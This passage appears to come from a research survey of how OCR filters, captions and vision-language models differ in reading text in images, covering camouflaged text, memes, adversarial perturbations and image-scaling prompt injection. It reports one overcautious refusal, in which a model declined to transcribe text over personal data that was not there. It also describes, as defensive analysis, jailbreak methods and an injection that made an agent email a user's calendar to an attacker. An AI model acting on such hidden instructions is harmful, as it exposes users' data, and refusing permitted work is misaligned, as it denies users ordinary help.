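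With faint text, the vision model probably has the advantage instead. An OCR detector drops a line that scores just below its threshold, but a vision encoder processes every patch of the image, so the line still affects the encoder's output, though perhaps too weakly for the model to use.

If a stain or a crossing-out covers part of a word, an OCR recogniser has to guess from the visible strokes and the rest of the line. A multimodal model can use the whole page, which helps it guess correctly but can also lead it to invent plausible text. Neither is consistently better at reading handwriting, as the earlier comparison of transcription services showed.

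Layout causes trouble mainly for OCR. On a page with two columns, a tool that reads straight across joins half of one sentence to half of another, so the text classifier receives neither sentence intact. The multimodal model retains information about where each patch of the image was. A message can also be spread over several places, with one word on a road sign and the next on a T-shirt. OCR may return both words, but the string doesn't show that they belong together. The model may be able to infer this because it has the picture.

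These are predictions based on how the systems work, and there are few direct tests. Researchers did find in 2023 that a harmful request in a picture could pass GPT-4V's OCR check and reach a model that could read it. The larger and more recent studies mostly compare models with people.

### What people read and models miss

People recognise shapes at many scales, and they can squint or step back to ignore fine detail. They also know how characters and words are put together. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) tested people and models on distorted Chinese characters and overlapping English words. People could still read them, but the models failed. The paper attributes this to the models not having human expectations about where one character or component ends and the next begins.

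*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) used 300 pictures that each contain two messages in the same place, one in thin outlines (fine detail) and one in soft shading (coarse shape). Ten people read both messages in 96% of the pictures. Six recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, read the outlined message in 80–100% of the pictures and the shaded message in at most 1%, even with a prompt that explained where to look. When the researchers shrank the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels, the outlines vanished and the models read the shaded message in 94–100%. The models can therefore read soft shading, but they almost never do when sharp outlines overlap it.

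The same weakness shows up in real uploads. In *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,076 images from a working moderation system, typically profile photos, in which the coarse structure of the picture forms text. They scored transcripts from 0 to 100 by how closely they matched the correct characters. People scored 98.6, Qwen3-VL 24.4, Claude Opus 5 22.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro 18.2 and GPT-6 Astra 8.3. The team selected hard cases, so the scores don't show how common such pictures are, but they do show that models newer than those of 2025 still have the problem.

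To find where the text gets lost, Peng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the encoder output of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifiers detected whether a picture contained hidden text almost perfectly (0.96–0.98), but they were much worse at identifying which of ten Chinese characters (0.72 at best) or ten Latin letters (0.61) it contained. Restricting them to the patches that formed the character raised the score to 0.77. The encoder's output therefore contains a strong signal that text is present but only weak information about what it says, and most of that information never reaches the transcript.

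Fine detail explains much of the difference. Blurring the picture raised the model's transcription score from 29.2 to 67.0 with the number of image tokens fixed at 64. Changing the contrast helped much less.

It is less clear how much shrinking the image helps. *SemVink* (2025) reports that shrinking raised models' accuracy on hidden text from almost zero to at least 91%. Peng and colleagues tried two reduced sizes on the same benchmark, and no unmodified model scored above 34% at either. The results may differ because of the sizes chosen or the scoring. On Peng and colleagues' own images, shrinking to an eighth barely changed the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The correct transcripts for those images also include ordinary visible text, which shrinking may make unreadable.

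### How much of the failure is the disguise?

A model might miss a harmful message because it can't read it, or because it would judge the message harmless even in plain type. *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents CamHarmTI, a benchmark of more than 4,500 posts in which a word hidden in the picture completes a harmful message. The paper included a plain version to tell the two explanations apart. (This team is different from the Li and colleagues who wrote *Making MLLMs Blind*.)

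GPT-4o read every word in plain black type. It read 91% of words when objects such as seashells formed the letters, 7% when the word appeared only as a change in brightness, and 0.3% when the word was formed by the arrangement of the whole scene. The best of the twelve models read 2.1% of the words in those scenes. A larger language model didn't help. Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.5% with 7 billion parameters and 0.6% with 72 billion.

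Four people who knew there was a word to find in each picture read 96–98% of the words. Another 114 people, who didn't know about the words, judged only whether a post was harmful. They recognised the harm in 64–89% of cases, depending on the type of picture and whether they used a phone or a computer. Whether people can read hidden text therefore depends partly on whether they are looking for it. The team had also scored candidate images on how well they hid the word from OCR, so these rates apply to well-hidden text.

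Training can teach a model to read such pictures. Li, Zhou and colleagues retrained only the encoder of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and its accuracy on the scene images rose from 0.5% to 89%. Adjusting only the early layers worked nearly as well. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to give the same output from the original image alone as it gave when it also had a shrunken copy and the correct answer. Its score rose from 26.5 to 88.6, but its score on a general OCR test fell from 879 to 833.

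This training helps a platform that uses the model as its moderator. It could make things worse for a main model behind an OCR filter, because the model would start to read requests that the OCR tool still misses. An upgrade to full-size images could have the same effect.

### SmuggleBench

The earlier handwriting figures come from SmuggleBench, a benchmark of 1,700 images that covers a much wider range of writing. Li and colleagues grouped around a million web images by appearance, and experts reduced the groups to nine techniques for hiding harmful text from a moderator. To build the benchmark, the team then gathered 1,100 images from communities that use these techniques and generated another 600.

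Li and colleagues describe two ways a model can fail. In "perceptual blindness", the model fails to read the words. In "reasoning blockade", it reads them but doesn't recognise the harm, because the surroundings look innocent.

Each model had to transcribe any text it found and then label the image safe or unsafe, so it acted as both extractor and classifier. The team measured the two jobs separately. They call the share of images labelled safe the attack success rate, which is a miss rate because every image is harmful. The text extraction rate is the share of images for which the model's response contained the characters of the harmful message. The first six techniques below belong to perceptual blindness and the last three to reasoning blockade.

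| Technique | Images | GPT-5: missed / extracted | Gemini 2.5 Pro: missed / extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny text | 200 | 98.0% / 18.2% | 80.0% / 40.2% |
| Partly covered text | 200 | 98.9% / 9.7% | 82.9% / 22.7% |
| Low contrast | 200 | 99.5% / 4.0% | 96.0% / 5.5% |
| Irregular handwriting | 200 | 95.4% / 15.8% | 60.8% / 44.4% |
| Artistic or distorted lettering | 200 | 100% / 11.1% | 91.0% / 21.1% |
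| Text formed by a scene | 400 | 99.5% / 0.3% | 98.8% / 1.8% |
| Buried in other text | 100 | 98.0% / 42.3% | 84.0% / 62.6% |
| Disguised as an everyday object | 100 | 99.0% / 58.0% | 87.0% / 72.0% |
| Split across the picture | 100 | 99.0% / 35.0% | 80.0% / 58.0% |

Overall, GPT-5 missed 98.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 84.5% and four Qwen3-VL models between 88% and 92%. GPT-5 extracted the text in 22% of cases, Gemini in 37% and the Qwen3-VL models in 29–31%. These averages give each technique equal weight. Counting every image equally lowers the extraction rate to about 15% for GPT-5 and 28% for Gemini, because the models could read almost none of the 400 scenes.

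The extraction rate is a loose measure because it checks only whether all the message's characters appear somewhere in the response, ignoring their order and how often they occur. A response containing "silk" would therefore count as a match for "kill". A long English transcript will contain most of the alphabet whether or not the model read the message, so the rate is probably too high for text buried in other text. Chance matches are much less likely in Chinese, the benchmark's other main language, because it has thousands of characters. The measure is strict in one respect, since a single missing character makes the whole message count as unread.

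Even so, misreading can't explain all of GPT-5's results. It extracted the message from 58% of the images that disguised text as everyday objects, but labelled 99% of all such images safe. A better extractor therefore wouldn't help with at least 57% of them, which GPT-5 labelled safe despite extracting the message.

Some of those misses may have little to do with disguise. Li and colleagues don't report how the models judged the same messages in plain type. In the CamHarmTI test, GPT-4o read all of the plain text but classified only 73% of the posts as harmful. If GPT-5 applied a similarly narrow definition of harm to the SmuggleBench messages, its 98.6% miss rate includes some messages that it read but didn't classify as harmful.

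Li and colleagues describe the text in the low-contrast group as "imperceptible", which is hard to reconcile with a benchmark of images that people can read. None of the six main models extracted more than 9% of this text, and a casual viewer might not read much more.

Li and colleagues also ran 28 models, some of them newer, on a tenth of the images. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 82% and Gemini 3 Pro 83%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's result, but there were too few images per technique for finer comparisons to mean much. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that models released since then still fail to read text formed by a picture's coarse structure, but may be able to read tiny or handwritten text.

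All of these tests use the model as a moderator, so they show what a platform would miss if it relied on one of these models to review public posts. They don't show what an OCR tool would extract from the same images, or what a model would do if the text were an instruction.

### What the remedies cost

Li and colleagues tried two remedies and measured how often each raised false alarms on harmless images from the web. The first was a longer prompt that told the largest Qwen3-VL model to look for strange textures, transcribe everything and consider hidden meanings. The miss rate fell from 90.4% to 83.2%, while the false-alarm rate rose from 1.5% to 4.2%. For text formed by a scene, the miss rate stayed at 99%, since more reasoning doesn't help with words the model hasn't read.

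As the other remedy, the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on half of the harmful images and an equal number of harmless ones, then tested it on the rest. The miss rate dropped from 95.0% to 13.5%, but the false-alarm rate rose from 1.6% to 8.2%.

Despite this apparent success, the model's extraction rate rose only from 24.8% to 34.9%. With low-contrast text, it blocked about three quarters of the images but extracted the message from fewer than 5%. Li and colleagues conclude that it mainly learned to recognise the style of these images. A platform might accept that because hidden writing is itself suspicious, but artists and advertisers also use odd lettering, and a model that blocks a style will block their pictures too. If few of the harmless test images had unusual lettering, the 8.2% figure understates how often the model would block harmless pictures from people who use it.

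Even if the trained model blocked only 8.2% of harmless files, that would be almost 82,000 a day on the example platform with a million daily uploads, about 66,000 more than before training. If all of the thousand harmful uploads used techniques from the benchmark, it would catch about 815 more of them. A platform could justify that trade-off if it sent flagged files to a lightweight second check, but hardly if it deleted them.

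### When a model acts on what it reads

A guardrail that protects a model also has to account for whether the model will do what the text in the picture asks. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) gave four models 1,000 harmful requests from SALAD-Bench, both as typed text and as plain black type on a white image. They turned off the guardrails of the three commercial models, so the results describe the models themselves. GPT-4o judged whether each answer gave any help with the request.

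| Model | Complied with typed text | With 6-pixel type in an image | Highest rate with any type size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 0.3% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 1.2% | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 85.0% | 15.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 23.9% | 48.2% |

Legibility limits how often the models comply with text in an image. Compliance rose mostly as the type grew from 6 to 10 pixels, and larger type made little difference. Heavy blur cut compliance to 0.7% for Claude and 27% for Mistral. Rotating the text by 30 degrees roughly halved the rate for both. Claude's fell from 18.0% to 8.3%, although the paper describes it as relatively stable under rotation. Two runs of the same condition differed by almost 5 points for Qwen3-VL, so its small gap between typed text and images may be noise.

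When models can read the text in a picture, they differ in how much they resist the requests it contains. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that GPT-4o complied with typed requests nearly five times as often as with the same requests in a picture, and Claude about twice as often. They did not establish the cause, but their results by type of prompt give some clues.

Nearly a quarter of the prompts contain character strings that a program tuned to make language models comply. GPT-4o complied with 76% of these prompts when they were typed and 5% when they were shown as images. A string tuned to act on typed tokens may well lose its effect when the model receives it as image patches, and these prompts account for well over half of GPT-4o's total drop. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-VL complied with them about equally often in both forms. Claude's rate also halved, from 43%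 to 21%, for jailbreaks written in ordinary language. Another likely cause is safety training that includes pictures, which OpenAI had already given GPT-4V. A model may also treat words in a picture as something to describe rather than an order, although the typed prompt here included an explicit instruction to follow them.

A low compliance rate can therefore mean that the model couldn't read the text or that it read the text and refused. Follow-up work by members of the same team at Cisco sorted the cases where the model didn't comply and found both kinds. Only the refusals would still provide protection once a later version of the model reads better.

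These images are fairly easy for an OCR filter. OCR handles black type on a white background best, so at the sizes the models could read, it would probably have given a text classifier almost every word.

### Text that only the model reads

So far, people have been the best readers, but in a study of brain scans, the models used text that people couldn't see. Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026), in *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, asked ten models whether each of 600 brain MRI studies showed a tumour. None of the models had been validated for diagnosis, and they weren't good at it. On clean scans, the median accuracy was 69%, and the median model reported a tumour in 41% of the cases that had none.

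The researchers then added text to the images. With a visible radiology report in the image, all ten models reported a tumour in every tumour-free case. With text that human reviewers couldn't perceive, the median model reported a tumour in 84% of tumour-free cases, and median accuracy fell to 43%. A prompt designed to protect the models against the imperceptible text lowered the median rate of false tumour reports from 84% to 67%, but three models still reported a tumour every time.

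The result for visible text is ambiguous, because a doctor would also give weight to a written report. The models' mistake was favoring the report over the scan. *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found the same preference in ten models on more general visual tasks. When the accompanying text contradicted the picture, the models tended to follow the text. Imperceptible text is worse, because nobody looking at the scan would know there was a report to question.

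Akbasli and colleagues recommend that hospitals track where images come from, treat text in them as untrusted, and require a person to verify the result. A radiologist who examines the scan independently could catch a falsely reported tumour, but would probably miss the text that caused the error. An OCR filter might be better at finding the text, if its detector were sensitive enough to pick up writing that people can't see. But the classifier would then receive a sentence about a tumour, which contains nothing harmful and would be normal in a hospital's files.

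## What does a caption or OCR text leave out of a picture?

Some harmful images would get past a text filter even if OCR returned every word in them, because the words may be harmless without the picture or there may be no words at all. A caption can describe some of what OCR misses, but the captioner has to choose what to mention.

### Words that need their picture

*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) presents a benchmark of 10,000 memes that Facebook built to test whether models can combine words with pictures. In its illustrative example, the line "love the way you smell today" is friendly over a photo of roses and an insult over a photo of a skunk. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) describes a pair from the dataset itself, in which the word "blast" suggests an explosion next to a man in traditional dress and a good time next to friends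 at a party.

For each hateful meme, annotators looked for the smallest change to either the picture or the words that would make it harmless. Kiela and colleagues call the resulting memes benign confounders. A model that has only learned to react to certain words, or to certain people in a photo, will get many of them wrong.

The benchmark supplies the text of every meme, so a text-only classifier works from an error-free transcript. In 2020, such a classifier got 62.8% of the test memes right, while two image-only classifiers got 52–53%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model that used both text and images got 69.5%, and trained annotators got 84.7%.

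A fifth of the test memes are harmless ones made by changing only the picture in a hateful meme, so the text is the same in both. If all of those hateful memes are in the test set too, a text-only filter can be right about only one meme in each pair, which limits its accuracy to 80%. The 2020 classifier scored well below that, so missing information explains only part of its errors.

Ordinary memes are probably easier for a text filter than these. Kiela and colleagues removed memes containing slurs, because those can be recognised from the word alone, and 40% of the test set is hate that can be recognised only from the words and picture together. Sharma and Patil (2026), in *Small Cues, Big Consequences*, identified the detail that decides the label in 9,895 memes from six existing collections. It was only in the text for 7,495 memes, only in the picture for 1,888 and in both for 512. These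 shares are rough because GPT-5.5 did the first round of labelling and later checks kept only clear cases.

Even a word that seems decisive may need context from the picture. On the hate portion of this collection, the better of two text-only classifiers got 63% right, and the best model combining text and image got 71%. The picture can also show that alarming words are harmless. One meme has the words "shoot them" over boys holding video game controllers, and a filter that received only the OCR text might well block it.

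### Where meme benchmarks stand now

By 2026, the best trained models were almost as accurate as the annotators on Hateful Memes. In *Learn Before You Judge*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL in three stages, first on background knowledge from Wikipedia, then on the labels, and finally on the memes it classified with the least confidence. The model then classified 83.5% of memes correctly, compared with 75.6% after training on the labels alone and 63.4% without any of this training.

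Some of the memes it still gets wrong use ordinary words. One shows two people in a kitchen making "vegetable soup", and the meme is an attack only because the people pictured have intellectual disabilities.

High scores on one collection of memes don't carry over well to another. Sharma and Patil trained four models on memes about the LGBTQ+ movement and tested them on Hateful Memes, where the best got 61% right. They also tested general models from early 2026, without further training, on 354 memes about COVID-19. Claude Opus 4.6 got 79%, GPT-5.5 69%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 68% and Kimi K2.6 62%, while their own trained model got 88%.

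A small text-only classifier trained on the same COVID-19 collection scored 76%, higher than three of the four general models. It is unlikely to understand memes better than GPT-5.5 does, but it had learned what this collection's annotators counted as harmful. The general models had only a short definition that included anything with "the potential to cause harm".

The labels "text-only" and "image-only" have also become less clear. In *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025), models that combined text and images did best, but an image-only version of CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text, beat the text-only version by a wide margin. According to the paper, this is probably because CLIP can read some of the words in the picture.

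### Pictures that replace words

A user can also replace a harmful word in a typed prompt with a picture. When OpenAI tested GPT-4V, it called these pictures image synonyms and gave the example of a knife standing for "kill". OCR would extract no text from a photo of a knife. A caption such as "a kitchen knife on a table" would be accurate, but a filter that checked it separately from the prompt would have no reason to block it.

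OpenAI took its existing text tests for GPT-4, on subjects such as self-harm advice and violent content, and replaced words with up to two pictures per prompt. It made training data in a similar way, with people discarding poor substitutions. The 97.2% refusal rate mentioned earlier came after this training, so a model can evidently learn to combine words and pictures. If OpenAI made the test and training prompts in the same way, the figure is weaker evidence of how the model handles other kinds of substitution. The training did not improve the OCR filter, which still received only the words.

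Recent products can still give typed text more weight than pictures. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) tested image-editing systems on safe and unsafe pictures paired with neutral or harmful instructions. With harmful instructions, the systems from Google and OpenAI allowed safe and unsafe pictures at rates within 0.4 percentage points of each other. With neutral instructions, the gap was 13–16 points. Yet a separate moderation model gave unsafe pictures with neutral instructions a higher average risk score (0.195) than safe pictures with harmful instructions (0.113). A system that relies this heavily on typed words may miss a harmful word that the user has replaced with a picture.

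### Why captions drop what matters

A caption is much shorter than a full description of the picture. In *CapArena* (2025), a captioning benchmark, judges are instructed to decide which aspects of a picture are important, since a caption can't include every detail, and to penalise captions that mention things not in the picture. Both rules are sensible, but a captioner trained to satisfy them will favour large objects it can identify confidently over a small, unclear badge.

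A captioner can also identify a symbol but miss its meaning. OpenAI found that GPT-4V recognized the historical meaning of the Templar Cross but not its adoption by hate groups in the United States. A caption from that model might well have described a medieval cross. The caption "two people cooking in a kitchen" accurately describes the vegetable soup meme but omits the fact that makes it hateful.

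Seeing the picture doesn't always settle whether it is harmful, either. In *Hate in Plain Sight* (2025), the best image classifier was 85% accurate on hate symbols shown plainly. Annotators for *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) disagreed about a picture of a rally with British flags. A text classifier given a caption that mentioned the rally and the flags would have even less information than the annotators had.

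Captioners usually have their own safety training, so they may soften a description or refuse to write one. Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Seeing the Threat*, asked Llama 3.2 Vision what text appeared in an image. The model consistently refused, saying it could not provide personal identity, although the image contained no personal information. If a service treated refusals as a warning sign, a captioner that refuses for the wrong reasons would cause many false alarms.

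Neutral wording can also leave out important details. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) replaces the media in posts with neutral descriptions from a small captioner. Its main finding, that showing a classifier earlier decisions improves its accuracy, held with all three captioners tested, with gains of 1.6 to 3.2 points for one model. But all three captions could omit the same menacing expression, so the consistent result doesn't show that they kept what mattered.

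Ren and colleagues' results suggest that even a caption written by the main model can omit content that is present in V(x). LLaVA, an older open model, couldn't correctly read out the words in an image, yet some of the vectors it computed from the image were closest to those for "method", "illegal" and "organ", which matched the subject of the text. This doesn't prove that the model would act on the omitted content.

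Researchers have tried to make captions more useful for moderation. *Detecting and Understanding Hateful Contents in Memes Through Captioning and Visual Question-Answering* (2025) adds several rounds of questions about the picture, which can reveal cues that OCR and the caption miss. *SafeCap* (2026) trains the captioner directly for safety. One model answers a question using the picture, a text-only model answers it using the caption, and a judge checks whether both recognised the risk.

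The judge in SafeCap also approves if neither model identified a risk, provided that neither gave harmful advice. This avoids penalising captions of harmless pictures, but it can also lead the captioner to miss the same risks as the model that saw the picture.

### Replacing the picture with a caption

Despite these losses, a model sometimes behaves more safely with a caption than with the picture itself. In *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave five models harmful typed requests with harmless pictures. Four gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time, but all five did so nearly 100% of the time without the pictures.

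Their method, ECSO, uses this difference. The model first answers normally, then judges whether its answer is harmful. If it is, the model writes a caption guided by the user's question and answers again using the caption instead of the picture, with an instruction to be harmless and ethical. ECSO changes how the main model answers rather than adding a separate filter, but it still tests what happens when text replaces a picture.

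Gou and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on eight categories of harmful request. For images showing a harmful phrase, ECSO raised the share of harmless answers from 48% to 90%. For images that combined such a phrase with a generated picture, it rose from 49% to 86%. (The paper prints starting averages of about 32%, which don't match its own results by category.)

ECSO converts a picture to text only when it flags the answer, so the loss in accuracy falls on very few questions. On three general tests, the five models wrongly flagged between 0% and 4.6% of harmless questions, and accuracy on one of the tests, MMBench, fell by at most 0.6 points. LLaVA flagged 1.2% of MMBench questions and lost about 0.4 points. If the converted questions account for all of that loss, roughly a third of them went from right to wrong. For ShareGPT4V, the same calculation gives about one in ten, or one in six when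 the caption is written without the user's question.

A caption written without the user's question can leave out details needed to answer it. In one example, a generic caption for a picture of two elephants left out their positions, and the model answered a question about the elephants incorrectly. When the captioner was given the question, it included their positions, and the model answered correctly. A guardrail that captions every upload before it knows what the user wants has only the generic caption.

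Part of the safety gain comes from removing the picture, however good the caption is. When Gou and colleagues gave LLaVA the caption and the picture together, the share of harmless answers to one set of requests fell from 91.8% to 85.6%. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*. They trained simple classifiers on the internal states of two older models to separate safe from unsafe requests. The classifiers were about 90% accurate when captions replaced the pictures, but only about 65% accurate with the pictures. Pictures shifted the internal states towards those produced by safe text, so the models were less likely to recognise a request as harmful.

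The second check of the user's text also matters. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) applied ECSO to harmful requests disguised in the typed text. With a blank white image, the share of successful attacks on one Gemini model still fell from 66% to 19%. The caption of a blank image contains nothing about the request, so its content can't explain the improvement. This result may not hold when the harmful content is in the picture.

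Studies of other kinds of request give mixed results:

| Study | What replaced or accompanied the picture | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *VLSBench* (2024) | Captions by GPT-4o, on 200 examples | Two multimodal models refused clearly more often |
| *Multimodal Situational Safety* (2024) | Captions by the model itself | Open models judged safety better in chat, but open and closed models did worse in tasks where they act in a physical setting |
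| *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) | Captions, on 400 examples | No improvement for two models and about 5% for a third |
| *MCBench* (2026) | Image descriptions | Models struggled to draw safety cues from the images themselves |

The difference seems to depend on whether the captioner mentions the danger. In *Multimodal Situational Safety*, open models sometimes described a hazard correctly in a caption but ignored it when they judged the picture directly, so writing a caption first helped. In the physical tasks, too much irrelevant detail in their captions misled them. *When Helpers Become Hazards* used everyday situations in which the risk was often a fine visual detail that the captions tended to leave out.

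Captions can also help with memes. *Read as You See* (Pan, 2025) used small multimodal models to write detailed descriptions of memes for text-only models to judge. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, where neither system was trained on the Hateful Memes labels, this method scored 72.5% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 63.4% from the images. The method also used a larger language model and better instructions, so the descriptions don't account for the whole difference, but the result fits the earlier point about usable information.

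### Pictures with nothing to extract

An adversarial perturbation is a slight change δ to the pixels of an image x, with every value in δ below a small limit. The model receives x + δ, and an attacker calculates δ to push the model towards a chosen response. This is possible because pixel values can change in tiny steps, and many tiny changes can together have a large effect on the encoder's output.

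A picture may carry a message without containing any text to extract. Suppose someone perturbs a photo of a beach. OCR still returns an empty string and the caption still mentions sand and sea, so E(x + δ) = E(x) even though V(x + δ) differs from V(x). A more detailed caption wouldn't help, because even a careful person would describe a beach.

The extractor may also be affected, depending on how well perturbations transfer from one model to another. The evidence on transfer is mixed. An earlier conference paper is titled *Failures to find transferable image jailbreaks between vision-language models*, while *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) reports highly transferable attacks on leading models. The two may be compatible, since making a model misdescribe a picture is probably easier than making it comply with a harmful request.

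Ren and colleagues tested four open models on perturbed images intended to elicit harmful answers. LLaVA complied without any refusal in 19% of cases, Llama 3.2 Vision in 9%, and Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL 2.5 in 2% each. These differences could come from poor transfer or from better safety training in the newer models. Training the encoder on perturbed images can also reduce transfer. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) calculated perturbations on each of two older models, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, and tested them on the other. Both models were more resistant after this training.

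For a caption filter, poor transfer isn't necessarily good news. If a perturbation makes the main model perceive a weapon in the beach photo and has the same effect on the captioner, the caption will mention a weapon and the filter can block it. If it affects only the main model, the caption stays accurate and harmless. A service that chooses an unrelated captioner, hoping for an independent check, may therefore be less likely to notice this kind of attack. (An attacker can also aim a perturbation at a guard model that takes the image directly.)

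## How do resizing and file formats make two readers see different things?

An adversarial perturbation takes effect in the encoder, but two readers can receive different content before that, when software prepares the file for each. A service may shrink a picture for the model but not for the filter. A PDF can show one text when software draws the page and yield another when software extracts the words.

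### Twelve pixels into three

The crudest way to shrink a row of twelve pixels to three is to keep every fourth pixel and ignore the other nine. If the three kept pixels are black and the rest are white, the original row looks mostly white, but the small copy is solid black. When a whole picture is reduced fourfold in each direction, this method keeps only one pixel in sixteen.

Averaging each group of four pixels uses all twelve, and the same row comes out light grey. But averaging erases fine detail, so a striped patch can come out identical to a plain grey one. On a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), pixels of 0, 100, 0 and 100 average 50, and so do four pixels of 50.

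Most software uses something in between. Bicubic resizing, for example, calculates each new pixel from 16 nearby ones, weighting some more than others. Software libraries also implement the same method differently, so two programs can make different small copies of the same file.

Suppose a filter runs OCR on the full-size picture, but the model receives a smaller copy. Text that disappears when the picture shrinks causes at most a false alarm. Text that appears only in the small copy is more dangerous because it gets past the filter and reaches the model. GPT-6 Astra's lowest level of detail shrinks the photo of the note nearly fourfold, so a reduction of that size isn't unusual. The service can prevent this kind of miss by giving the filter the same small copy.

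### Text that appears in the small copy

Researchers showed in 2019 that someone could deliberately make a picture that changes when software resizes it. *Exploring an Attack on Image Scaling Algorithms* (Bentham's Gaze, 2021) describes their example, a picture of sheep that turns into a wolf when shrunk. The risk is greater with a multimodal model that can use tools, because the resized picture can contain a written instruction for the model to follow.

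*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in August 2025, reports prompt injections that worked this way on Google's command-line tool for Gemini, the Gemini website and API, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, another company's assistant. Someone who inspected the uploaded picture carefully would have found nothing wrong with it. Vertex AI Studio showed users this full-size picture while the model received the small one, and the command-line tool had no preview.

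In the main demonstration, a user gave the command-line tool a harmless-looking picture. The tool was connected to Zapier, a service that lets software act in other apps, and the default configuration approved every action automatically. The text in the small copy got the model to send the user's Google Calendar data to an attacker's email address.

Trail of Bits showed that several products had the weakness, but it gives no success rates, and its researchers first had to work out how each product resized pictures. The demonstrations also compare only what the user and the model receive. OCR on the full-size picture might have picked up traces of the text that a person would overlook, but that is a guess.

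The firm recommends that services limit the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking them. A service that has to change a picture should show the user the version the model receives, even in command-line tools and APIs. The firm doesn't consider switching to a less vulnerable resizing method a reliable fix. Its strongest recommendation is that text in a picture shouldn't be able to trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit approval. In the calendar demonstration, an approval step would have given the user a chance to stop the email. A preview is less dependable because it doesn't help when an agent fetches pictures itself and nobody is looking.

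How much a picture has to shrink before a model reports its hidden text depends on how the picture carries that text. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested 300 pictures of 512 by 512 pixels on four commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They counted a success only if the model failed to report the hidden instruction at full size but did report it in a smaller copy. The success rate averaged 58.75% at 64 pixels, 17.68% at 128, 6.85% at 224 and 5.60% at 336.

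Zhao and colleagues treat a width of 64 pixels, which is far below anything the services described earlier send to a model, as a stress test. The low rates at larger sizes are only partly reassuring, because the team selected its training pictures for how they behaved at 64 pixels, and the drop partly reflects that selection. The pictures also rely on coarse shapes that emerge from a busy texture, much like the outlined and shaded messages in the earlier comparison of people and models. These rates don't apply to the Trail of Bits pictures, which exploited the arithmetic of a particular resizing method. The test shows that the models didn't report the text at full size, but it doesn't establish that people can't see it.

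A model may also read an instruction without obeying it. When Zhao and colleagues put the pictures on web pages for an AI agent to use, the agent followed the instruction in only about 4% of cases.

The team built a detector that checks whether a picture's meaning stays consistent across sizes. It cut the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% when the attacker had one round to adapt to it. It rejected none of the matched clean pictures. The reduction is useful, but about a quarter of the original attacks still succeeded, and a determined attacker would try far more than one round of adaptation.

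### Different pictures, identical data

Shrinking can also make two different pictures the same, like the striped and grey patches. Cakiroglu and colleagues built pairs of pictures that need different answers to the same question but reach a model as identical data. In one pair, a maths problem has three marks in one picture and two in the other, so a claim about the number of marks can be right for only one. After the service halves the width and height of both pictures, every pixel value in the two copies matches.

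A resizer calculates each new pixel as a weighted sum of old ones, usually with whole-number weights. If a change brightens some old pixels and darkens others in the right proportion, the sum stays the same. With plain averaging, for instance, raising one pixel by 20 and lowering its neighbour in the same group by 20 doesn't change the new pixel.

Of the 20 bicubic resize configurations the team examined, 17 allowed such pairs. All 17 shrink the picture by a whole number, such as 2 or 3, while the other three use fractional ratios. Changes that cancel out exist at every ratio, but a pixel can change by at most 255. At a ratio of 1.5, the smallest change that cancels out would exceed five billion. The three negative results cover only patterns that could be added to any picture, so they don't rule out collisions between particular pictures under those configurations.

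Changing the resizing method doesn't solve the problem. Across 28 combinations of method and ratio, no method ruled out such pairs at every ratio. Area scaling, a form of averaging, had a reputation for resisting the sheep-and-wolf kind of attack, but it still allowed exact collisions at the whole-number ratios in this study. Replacing pixel-skipping with averaging therefore makes it harder for new text to appear, but resizing can still erase a difference between two pictures.

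Once the difference between two pictures is lost, further reasoning by the model can't recover it. The model receives the same data and question for both pictures, so it has the same probability of giving each answer. Prompting it to look again or taking a vote among ten sampled answers doesn't help, because every attempt uses the same data. The model's average accuracy on such a pair is therefore 50%, as it is for a filter that gets the same text from two files. Only new information from the original file can help, such as a close-up of the relevant area at a higher resolution.

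The test results matched the theory. In three models, all 45 pairs that should have produced identical data did, and none of the 147 control pairs did. The team compared the models' output scores on 18 pairs, and the scores were exactly equal.

A system that can't detect that evidence is missing may waste computation looking for it. Cakiroglu and colleagues tested two automatic rules for deciding when a model should use more computation on a question. Both chose extra processing for all 80 pairs tested, although it couldn't help with any of them. On 1,280 ordinary benchmark items, always taking a higher-resolution crop lowered accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, whereas choosing the best action for each item would have raised it by 5.8. The difficulty is identifying which items need another look and where to look.

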